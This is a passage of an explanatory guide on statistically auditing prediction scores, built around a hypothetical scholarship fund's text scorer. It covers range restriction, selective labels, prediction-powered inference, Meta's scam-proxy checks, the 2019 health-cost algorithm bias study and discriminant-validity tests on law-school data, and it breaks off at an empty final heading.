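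The reason is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only a narrow band of scores is observed. Here x is the score and y is the panel's rating, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the whole pool. If both follow normal curves and correlate at 0.30, then y = 0.30x + e, where e is the part of the rating that the score doesn't predict. The variance of e is 1 − 0.30² = 0.91.

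Only people with x above 1.645 win. On a normal curve, the values above that point average 2.063, and their variance is 1 + (1.645 × 2.063) − 2.063², or about 0.138. The standard deviation among winners is therefore √0.138 = 0.37, which is 3.7 points on the text score instead of 10. The unpredicted part of the rating varies as much as before. The correlation among winners is then

0.30 × 0.37 / √(0.30² × 0.138 + 0.91) ≈ 0.12.

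A trustee who saw that figure might scrap the software, although the score would be just as informative about the whole pool as before. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks those who passed. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) quote him in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* and complain that researchers still publish uncorrected figures.

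The fund can reverse the calculation with a formula named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike. If r is the correlation among winners and u is the standard deviation of scores in the pool divided by that among winners, the correlation in the pool is ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²). With r = 0.116 and u = 2.7, this gives 0.30 again. The formula works only if the relation between score and quality follows the same straight line throughout the pool, with the same scatter around it. The fund can't tell from data on the winners whether that holds among the other 9,500.

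The corrected figure is also imprecise. With 500 winners, the interval around 0.12 runs from 0.03 to 0.20, and the correction widens it to between 0.08 and 0.48. The random sample of 300 gave a narrower interval, 0.19 to 0.40, from fewer people and without any assumption about people nobody assessed.

The fund's case is simple because it selects on the score alone. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes medical schools in Austria that similarly admit students purely on an entrance examination. Most institutions combine several criteria, which adds a second distortion. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admitted the top fifth on the sum of a test and school grades. Test and grades were unrelated among applicants but correlated at −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with a poor test result needed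 excellent grades to get in. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. The simple Thorndike formula recovered only part of the difference, even after an adjustment for grades. On average it fell short by 0.07 when the school admitted 30 percent of applicants and by 0.14 when it admitted 10 percent. Methods that took account of both criteria came within 0.03.

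Corrections for range restriction can also be too large. Sackett and colleagues report that for decades, reviewers of research on hiring tests estimated range restriction from studies that had tested applicants, then applied the same correction to every study. About 80 percent of the studies had tested current employees, who had usually been hired by other means, so there was little restriction to correct. Largely as a result, a standard review from 1998 put the correlation between general cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51. The revised estimate was 0.31, and studies from this century give 0.23.

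Oh, Le and Roth replied that restriction can be substantial among current employees. Sackett and colleagues accept this when an employer was very selective and had used a test much like the new one, but they doubt that such cases are typical. They advise against correcting for restriction without a sound basis for estimating it. The fund has one, because it knows every applicant's score and chose the winners by score alone.

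### Learning about the people who were turned away

The fund can avoid the problem entirely because rejected applicants can do a set task as easily as winners can. A lender can't observe whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan. The fund would be in the same position if its target were what people achieve with a scholarship.

Such outcomes are selective labels, and a model trained only on them can become steadily more confident in a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone of that type succeeds. Each time the developers retrain the model on the accepted cases, the best fit is the most extreme version of the same rule, because the data include nobody of the type it rejects.

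**Random admission.** The most direct remedy is to accept a few people regardless of their scores. The fund could award 450 scholarships by rank and draw the other 50 winners at random from everyone else. If the score correlates at 0.375 with quality, the winners' average quality would fall from 0.77 to 0.71 standard deviations above the pool's average. But the fund would see how people with low scores do when they get the money. With only 50 random winners a year, an estimated correlation would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the fund would have to combine several years of data.

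Random admission is harder to defend where a mistake could injure someone, but it is sometimes possible with safeguards. In a study that Zimmermann and colleagues mention, learner drivers who had failed their theory test took the practical test anyway. The researchers hid these drivers' practical results and checked whether statistical methods could recover the true correlation between the two tests, and one widely used method did well.

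**Differences in leniency.** Some judges release more defendants than others, and these differences provide some of the evidence that random admission would, without changing any decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) cites work by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses them to test a model. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 percent of defendants and another 70 percent. An auditor takes the people the lenient judge released and removes those the model scores as riskiest, until only 70 percent of that judge's cases remain. If a smaller share of this group reoffends than of the people the stricter judge released, the model's selection was better than the stricter judge's.

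The method needs random assignment and at least one lenient decision-maker, and it provides no information about people whom even the most lenient judge would detain. The fund might apply it to old awards if individual readers once decided on randomly assigned piles of statements. It can't be used where software applies the same cut-off to everybody, because it relies on differences in leniency between decision-makers.

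**Bounds.** An auditor who makes no assumptions about the missing outcomes can still calculate the lowest and highest values a rate could take. Suppose 300 of the 500 scholarship winners do well. If the fund had supported all 10,000 applicants, the share who did well could have been anywhere from 3 percent, if none of the other 9,500 succeeded, to 98 percent, if all of them did. If a bank approves 80 percent of applicants and 5 percent of those approved default, the default rate among all applicants must lie between 4 and 24 percent. Bounds are narrower, and so more useful, for institutions that accept most people. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives such bounds for the risk of very bad outcomes, and a method for deciding which missing outcomes are most worth paying to observe.

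**Sensitivity analysis.** An auditor can narrow the bounds by making an assumption about the missing cases, then show how the answer depends on it. If the people the bank refused would have defaulted between one and four times as often as its customers, the overall rate would be between 5 and 8 percent. Critics who dispute the factor of four can recalculate with another number. In medicine, experts can sometimes judge individual cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* deals with patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of earlier treatment decisions. It uses specialists' estimates of what would have happened, and evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes.

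Some researchers estimate the missing outcomes by weighting accepted people to represent similar people who were rejected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for an exact answer. The recorded data must account for any connection between the decision and the outcome, and every kind of person must have had some chance of acceptance. The first condition fails when a judge notices something in court that isn't in the file. The fund fails to meet the second every year, because nobody who scores below about 66 can win a scholarship. Weighting can't correct for this, so a fund interested in later achievements should reserve some places for a lottery.

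### A language model as a rater

Expert time is the main cost of a reference measure, and a language model could rate all 10,000 portfolios for very little money. Its ratings may be accurate, but the fund can find out only by comparing them with the panel's on a random sample. Having the model rate each portfolio twice is no substitute, since it may repeat the same mistakes and produce almost identical ratings.

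A language model might also give higher ratings to the polished prose that the text score rewards. Its ratings would then agree with the text score for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and the fund would mistake a shared bias for evidence of the link. The fund can reduce this risk by giving the model the work without the statement. Mozer also points out that a model's accuracy may differ between kinds of text, that its answers depend on the wording of the instructions, and that companies update their models without notice. If the panel checked ratings from one version and a later version rated the remaining portfolios, the check might not apply to those portfolios. The fund should therefore use one version and one set of instructions for all ratings.

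*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) takes a similar view of survey research. Language models can predict people's survey answers with some accuracy, but the predictions may vary too little or exaggerate differences between groups. Wei and Zhu argue that researchers should keep interviewing people and use the predictions to get more information from each interview.

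### Prediction-powered inference

The method that Wei and Zhu use is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and a great many predictions. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction for everyone and add the average error, measured on the cases for which they also have the truth:

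estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (truth − prediction) in the checked sample.

Suppose the language model's ratings of all 10,000 portfolios average 62 out of 100. For the 300 randomly chosen applicants whose portfolios the panel also rates, the model's average is 63 and the panel's is 55, so the model's ratings are on average 8 points too high. The estimate for the whole pool is therefore 62 − 8 = 54. This is a point lower than the panel's average because the model's ratings suggest that the sample happened to be slightly better than the pool.

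The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the sample shows the model's typical error. A good model makes the estimate more precise. If the predictions account for a share R² of the variance in the truth, n checked cases give about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) cases would without the model. A language model whose ratings correlated at 0.8 with the panel's would have an R² of 0.64 and make 300 expert assessments as precise as about 830. The text score's correlation of 0.30 with the panel gives an R² of 0.09, which would make 300 assessments as precise as about 330. Text scores for all 10,000 applicants would therefore add about as much precision as assessing 30 more people.

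The gains in practice can also be modest. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Models trained on survey data made estimates of averages as precise as if the sample were about 7 to 12 percent larger, and language models helped less. The gains were generally smaller for estimates of how two quantities are related, which is what the fund's audit is about.

Mozer shows that the basic formula is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976. They have had fifty years to study its weaknesses, and Mozer urges newer users to borrow their checks. One check is to calculate a separate correction for each group the fund wants to compare, because a single correction does not remove any difference in the model's errors between groups.

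All of this depends on a representative sample. Suppose the panel had rated only the 500 winners' portfolios, and the model overrates these by 15 points because polish raises its ratings as well as the text score. The formula would give 62 − 15 = 47 for the whole pool, which is 7 points too low if the true average is 54. Rating more winners would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

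### Meta's scam estimate

Meta has run into this problem with real data. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to check proxies before relying on them. The package compares each proxy with a "primary outcome", such as an expert's verdict, at four levels.

| Level | Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with known outcomes resemble the whole population? | Reweight them, or collect more if the weights are too uneven |
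| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome case by case? | Subtract a constant error or recalibrate; replace a proxy that ranks cases badly |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right average or total? | Apply prediction-powered inference |
| Domain | Is the relation stable between periods, places or experiments? | Adjust for past differences and widen the margin of error |

The domain level needs data from several settings, such as the 22 past experiments on which Meta tested a prediction of nonpayment. The advice to replace a proxy that ranks badly matters most to the fund, because recalibration changes the scores but not their order, so the same 500 people would win.

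Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting a proxy can make an estimate worse. The correction has its own sampling error, equal to the standard deviation of the proxy's errors divided by the square root of the number of checked cases. If the language model's errors had a standard deviation of 12 points, the sampling error would be 12/√300, or about 0.7 points, and correcting a bias smaller than that would make the estimate worse on average. An auditor may still reasonably prefer to correct, because the fund can calculate how much error the correction adds but can't be sure how large an uncorrected bias is.

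In one of the company's applications, analysts wanted to estimate the share of accounts on a messaging platform involved in scams. They had more than a million accounts and expert verdicts on about 42,000. The verdicts came from a review queue in which accounts already flagged as suspicious were heavily overrepresented. The three candidate proxies were a scaled-up form of human review and two classifiers built on language models.

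The experts had found scams in 31.9 percent of the accounts they reviewed. After the analysts weighted these accounts to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0 percent. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data, but Darmon and colleagues say that the relative sizes are preserved.)

An invented example shows how weighting can have such a large effect. Suppose that 80 percent of reviewed accounts are flagged, compared with only 5 percent of all accounts on the platform, and that 40 percent of flagged accounts and 1 percent of unflagged accounts are scams. The scam rate is then about 32 percent among reviewed accounts and 3 percent on the platform. To correct for this difference, each unflagged account in the sample has to count 76 times as much as a flagged one. In a sample of 1,000 reviewed accounts, the weighted estimate would therefore depend heavily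 on the 200 unflagged accounts, of which about two would be scams.

Meta's sample had the same weakness. For the human-review proxy, the reviewed and target accounts looked similar enough on average, but the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size failed the package's check. Darmon and colleagues therefore call 3.0 percent the best available estimate rather than the true value.

The proxies also did badly. On the unweighted sample, the human-review proxy's labels had closely matched the experts' labels. After weighting, it caught only 17.3 percent of scam accounts, and the two language-model classifiers caught 31.6 and 30.1 percent. The analysts rejected all three proxies.

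Prediction-powered inference lowered the human-review proxy's estimate of the scam rate from 13.9 percent to 10.7 percent, still about three and a half times the weighted figure. The correction was based on the proxy's errors in a queue full of suspicious accounts, but most accounts on the platform are ordinary. An analyst who hadn't checked the sample first could have reported 10.7 percent with a margin of error that looked reasonable.

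When weighting fails, Darmon and colleagues suggest collecting outcomes for the missing kinds of cases, limiting the claim to the population or segments the sample covers well, or reporting a range. Meta's team decided to build a new proxy that combines several methods. The new proxy may catch more scams, but the true rate will remain uncertain until experts review more accounts from outside the queue.

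## Comparing the score with the target, overall and by group

The fund now has a text score and a panel rating for each of 300 randomly chosen applicants. It can compare the two in several ways, and each comparison can miss a fault that another would reveal.

### The basic comparisons

The simplest comparison is the correlation, which is 0.375 after correction for noise in the panel's ratings. It describes the whole range of scores, but the fund's decision depends on the top 5 percent. Suppose the software can tell poor work from average work but not average work from excellent work, so that expected quality rises by 0.75 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score up to a score of 50 and then levels off. The correlation would still be 0.375, but the 500 winners would do no better work, on average, than people picked at random from those who scored above 50.

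To look for such a plateau, the fund can sort the 300 people into fifths by score and average the panel's ratings within each fifth. The top fifth should average 0.52 standard deviations above the pool if quality rises in a straight line, and 0.30 if it plateaus. But an average for 60 people has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the fund couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The stratified sample would work better because it includes 150 people from the top 1,000. They should average 0.66 with a straight line and 0.30 with a plateau, and the margin of error falls to about 0.2.

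Averages don't show how often the fund picks somebody outstanding. To measure that, the fund has to decide what counts as good work and find the share of winners who reach that standard. At a correlation of 0.375, about 90 of the 500 winners are among the best 500 of the 10,000, while about 400 are better than average, so the fund should choose the standard before it sees the results. The count also ignores near misses. If the standard is the best 500, a winner whose work ranks 501st counts the same as one whose work ranks 9,000th.

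### What the fund gains by using the score

A short formula gives the average quality of the winners. Let x be the text score and Q the quality of the work, both in standard deviations from the pool's average. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, people with score x have an average quality of ρx. The fund selects on the score alone, so it can average ρx over the people it selects:

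average Q among the selected = ρ × average x among the selected.

In a standard normal distribution, the average of the top share p is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by p. For the top 5 percent, the cut-off is 1.645 and the height is 0.103, so the average is 0.103/0.05 = 2.06. With a correlation of 0.375, the winners' average quality is 0.375 × 2.06 = 0.77 standard deviations above the pool's average. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 and a gain of 2.06, so the text score achieves 37.5 percent of the greatest possible gain. The confidence interval for the correlation, 0.24 to 0.50, gives a gain of 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations.

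The formula depends on the straight line. With the plateau, the winners would average 0.30, less than half of what the formula predicts.

A gain of 0.77 is also less impressive if a trivial rule achieves nearly as much. Suppose the number of words in a statement correlates at 0.24 with the panel's ratings, or 0.30 after correction. Giving the money to the 500 people with the longest statements would then yield a gain of 0.30 × 2.06 = 0.62, only 0.15 less than the software's. Even that advantage would be uncertain. If text score and length correlated at 0.6 with each other, the difference between their uncorrected correlations with the ratings, 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, would have a margin of error of about 0.1.

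### Comparing groups

Suppose the fund's readers scored applicants who write in a second language 4 points lower for equally good work, and the software learned to do the same. If these applicants' work is as good as everyone else's, their chance of scoring above the cut-off falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. Separate correlations for the two groups wouldn't reveal the penalty, because subtracting 4 points from everyone in a group doesn't change its correlation.

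The fund can compare the quality of work by second-language applicants and others with the same score. With the penalty, the second-language applicants would do better work, but only by 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15 standard deviations. If 60 of the 300 people in the sample write in a second language, the margin of error is about 0.34, so the fund would probably miss a penalty that more than halved these applicants' chances.

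It should therefore also compare scores at equal ratings, where the gap is the full 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7. But if one group does better work on average, noise in the ratings can create a gap in this comparison even when there is no penalty.

Auditors often compare error rates as well, and these can differ between groups even when a flag means the same thing in each. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the reason from a study of COMPAS, the reoffending score. For any group,

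FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of people who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. In Chouldechova's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. If 60 percent of flagged people in each group reoffended, and the score missed 40 percent of reoffenders in each group, it would wrongly flag 42 percent of Black non-reoffenders and 26 percent of White ones. The gap matters to the people flagged, but it doesn't by itself show that the score measures something different in each group.

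### The health-cost study

The best-known comparison of a target across groups at equal scores concerns software that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used product's scores, its inputs and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders can rarely get. They didn't name the maker, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum.

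The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance. Each year the software calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme, which offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

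The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker, on average, to reach the same score.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues then simulated a programme without this gap. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Among patients whom the hospital would automatically identify, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

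No hospital could have achieved that result simply by installing a better model, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have. The 46.5 percent figure measures how much the gap mattered at the cut-off. The models the researchers later trained on other labels produced much lower percentages.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. The difference was well within chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

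### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

The software was trained to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

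Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that mistrust and discrimination also reduce the care patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

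A simplified example shows why predicting cost accurately leads to errors about need. Cost C and need H are on the same scale, with C = H for White patients and C = H − d for Black patients, where d is the care they need but don't get. If the score predicts cost correctly in both groups, patients with score r have an average cost of r, so their average need is r if they are White and r + d if they are Black. The more accurately the score predicts cost within each group, the more closely it reproduces the gap d.

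Autor (2025) describes the same problem in terms of averages in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides. A label can be right on average for the whole population but too low for Black patients and too high for White patients, because the two errors cancel out.

Leaving race out doesn't prevent this, because past costs already reflect the missing care. If the inputs had described only illness and revealed nothing about race, equally ill patients would have received equal scores. The model would then have overestimated Black patients' costs, and a developer who checked calibration by race might have tried to correct this by fitting a separate model for each group. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, warn that such a step can introduce unfairness with respect to the target, because it improves the model's calibration to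 a biased label.

There were reasons to choose cost, since sick people generally cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence reviewed by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues suggests that such programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Total cost is therefore a doubtful label even for a hospital whose only aim is to save money.

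### Trying other labels

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three left out race and differed only in the label they predicted. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent of those held out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
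|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performed best on the outcome closest to its own label, but the differences were modest. The Black share of the group, however, nearly doubled from one model to another. Someone who looked only at predictive performance could have chosen any of the three without realising how much the choice mattered to patients.

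When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

That figure makes the new label look somewhat better than it is, because it measures bias by chronic conditions, and the new label was designed to take more account of health. A harder test would use an outcome that neither label contains, such as blood pressure. The conclusion that the label caused most of the problem is still well supported, because the rest of the model stayed the same.

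### If the records of illness are biased too

One objection is that the researchers replaced one biased record with another. A chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If seeing doctors less often makes cost a biased measure of need, it could also bias a count of diagnoses.

Measurement error in the health study probably led it to understate the gap between Black and White patients. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), though more emergency visits, so doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the true gap at equal scores was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

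An analyst can also calculate how large an error in the other direction would overturn the result. The gap in recorded illness at equal scores is the true gap plus any difference between the groups in recording error. If the records contain 70 percent of White patients' conditions, they would have to contain 88 percent of Black patients' conditions for the two groups to be equally ill. Anyone who attributes the gap to recording error would have to explain why doctors diagnose Black patients so much more completely.

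The researchers' second reply was to compare blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which don't depend on a doctor's decision to record a diagnosis. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, worse kidney function, and more severe diabetes and anaemia. The differences in blood pressure and blood sugar implied mortality differences of 7.6 and 30 percent. Doctors still decide whom to test, so these results could mislead if doctors tested Black patients only when they already looked ill. But that error would have to recur across several different tests to explain the whole pattern.

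Mhasawade and colleagues work out when a second measure can expose a fault in the first. Their condition is that, among people with the same true value of the target, the second measure must not depend on group. If such a measure then differs between groups at equal scores, the target must differ too. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap. The condition itself involves the unobserved target, so data alone can't confirm it. (The reasoning changes for a measure that causes the target instead of resulting from it. There, no difference at equal scores is the informative result.)

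Using several imperfect measures can help if their errors have different causes. Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested structural equation models, which estimate a hidden quantity such as health from what several indicators have in common. One version used the same scale for everyone. The other fitted a separate scale to each group, which removes differences between the groups' averages, whether they come from measurement error or real differences in health. In simulations, the common scale gave better-calibrated risk scores and smaller errors within groups.

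The fund faces the same objection about its panel. Suppose second-language applicants receive the same average rating as other applicants with equal text scores. If the experts underrate second-language applicants' work by 0.2 standard deviations, its true quality is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than that of other applicants' work with the same score. The fund should report how its conclusion changes for several plausible values of that bias, and use judges from other traditions to narrow the range.

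### What has happened since 2019

In a statement reported in NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum welcomed the researchers' confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost", as its designers intended. The researchers announced an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to develop a better label and include it in a future version. Autor's slides, revised in December 2025, still end with that plan and include no later result.

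Within days, New York's financial and health departments wrote to Optum's parent company, asking it to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Another developer, Milliman, applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and reported in 2020 that it had found no sign of racial bias. Those models used diagnoses, so the result doesn't show that products using other data are unbiased, but it does show that a developer can run the comparison on its own software.

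A federal rule issued in 2024 forbids the healthcare organisations it covers from discriminating through such tools, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, last checked in February 2026). They had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology wrote that year that a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance had made enforcement harder to predict. A court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

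The duty to identify tools fits the 2019 case poorly. A hospital would have had to list the software because it used age and sex, but would not have found race among the inputs. The problem was the label, which the identification duty doesn't mention. The general ban could still apply, but a hospital would need to compare patients' health at equal scores to discover the problem.

Spending also remains the basis of much larger decisions. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare, accounts for more than $450 billion a year, and a formula that predicts spending determines what its insurers receive. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) describes two algorithms designed to meet fairer spending targets for minority groups instead of matching what Medicare has spent on them in the past. Past spending doesn't show how much care people should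 have received, so setting those targets requires a judgment.

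## Checking whether the score measures something else

The text score correlates at 0.30 with the panel's ratings, but it may mainly measure something other than quality, such as how fluently the applicant writes. If fluent writers tend to do slightly better work, a score that mainly ranked applicants by fluency would also correlate with quality.

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test measures something other than what it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same quality that use different methods. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not mainly capture some other quality. A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with measures of something it is supposed to differ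 from.

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "agree" to everything. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

The fund could measure fluency as well as quality. Suppose a program rates the fluency of each statement, and language teachers rate a short text that the 300 sampled applicants write under supervision. The correlations might look like this, with the figures for the same quality measured by two methods in bold:

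| | Text score | Program's fluency rating | Panel's rating of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's fluency rating | 0.70 | | |
| Panel's rating of the work | **0.30** | 0.20 | |
| Teachers' fluency rating | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.25 |

The text score's correlation of 0.30 with the panel's quality ratings is weak convergent evidence. But Campbell and Fiske also require it to exceed the score's correlation with a different quality measured by a different method. The score's correlation with the teachers' fluency ratings is 0.50, even though the teachers never saw the statements. The difference of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Noise in the panel's ratings doesn't explain the difference either. If the teachers' ratings have a reliability of 0.9, correcting both correlations for noise gives 0.375 for quality and 0.53 for fluency, so the score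 still measures fluency more than quality.

Real measures often do worse. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child more than the separate traits. Psychologists still cite the method heavily, and Marsh et al. recently proposed an extended version.

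### Tests that a faulty score would fail

Passing a test is evidence for a score only if a faulty score would probably have failed. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test severe. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an early example from medicine. In 1799 John Haygarth tested metal rods that supposedly cured pain by drawing out disease. Patients had reported relief, but they would have done so whether the metal worked or they merely expected it to. Haygarth treated patients with wooden imitations, and they reported similar relief.

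The fund can calculate how likely its tests are to detect bias. With its sample of 300, comparing the quality of work at equal scores has only about a 14 percent chance of detecting a 4-point penalty against second-language applicants, so a score with that penalty would pass about six times out of seven. Comparing scores at equal quality raises the chance of detection to about 83 percent, so a pass on that comparison would be worth reporting.

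### Coston's test, step by step

Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that the score is faulty, meaning it predicts some forbidden outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones. The score passes only if the data make that assumption implausible.

1. **Choose the outcomes.** The auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the score must not chiefly predict. A law school might accept grades and passing the bar exam, and forbid race. Each outcome must have two values, such as above or below the median grade.
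2. **Calibrate the score to each outcome separately.** A model trained on grades doesn't produce probabilities of being White. Using data set aside for the purpose, the auditor fits the curve P = 1/(1 + e^(As + B)) to each outcome, where s is the score and A and B are constants. This shows how well somebody could predict each outcome from the score.
3. **Calculate the loss for each case.** The usual choice is log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90 percent and 2.30 if it was 10 percent.
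4. **Compare the losses case by case.** With one acceptable outcome, the auditor tests whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the larger loss. With several, the auditor ranks the losses within each case, averages the forbidden outcome's rank, and shuffles the losses many times to see what ranks chance would produce.
5. **Correct for the number of tests.** The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the score were faulty. Four independent tests with a limit of 0.05 would give a faulty score about a 19 percent chance of passing at least one. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

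### The law-school results

Coston tried this on records of American law students. Coston's model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Coston also trained versions designed to hide race or gender. In these, a second model predicted the trait from the first model's internal representation of each student, and training penalised the first model when those predictions were correct.

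The ordinary model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and the best predicted for only 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91 percent. The version designed to hide race also failed. It would have passed without the calibration step, because its raw scores were far from the probability that a student was White, but those scores still contained information about race that calibration recovered.

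But the 91 percent is hard to interpret because 93 percent of the students were White. Suppose the scores were random numbers. After calibration, they would give every student a 93 percent chance of being White, for a loss of 0.07 if the student was White and 2.66 otherwise. They would also give every student a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, for a loss of 0.69. The scores would therefore predict race better than grades for 93 percent of students, even though they contained no information about either.

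Coston's results for family income show the same effect. About 8 percent of applicants were in the top income bracket, and the model could hardly identify them. Its AUC was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92 percent of cases, which is also the share of applicants outside the top bracket.

Average losses have the same weakness. If the score were just random numbers, the average loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, a difference of 0.44. When Coston compared race with a single acceptable outcome, the difference was 0.50. Even after calibration, an evenly split outcome is harder to predict than a lopsided one.

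The AUC is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is.

| Outcome | AUC of the ordinary model | AUC of the version designed to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model separates students by race better than by any measure of success, so Coston's concern about it is justified. The version designed to hide race, by contrast, predicts race about as well as it predicts grades and bar exam results, and its failure may be due mostly to the 93 percent. Coston also notes that the data are missing some students, particularly non-White ones.

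Base rates can also let a bad score pass the test. If the acceptable outcome went much more often one way than the other, and the forbidden one were evenly split, random numbers would pass, so the test would not be severe. An auditor can avoid this by choosing outcomes that are about equally common. The fund, for example, could use an above-median panel rating as the acceptable outcome and an above-median fluency rating as the forbidden one. The auditor can instead measure how much the score reduces each loss compared with predicting from the base rate alone.

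### COMPAS, and what a pass leaves open

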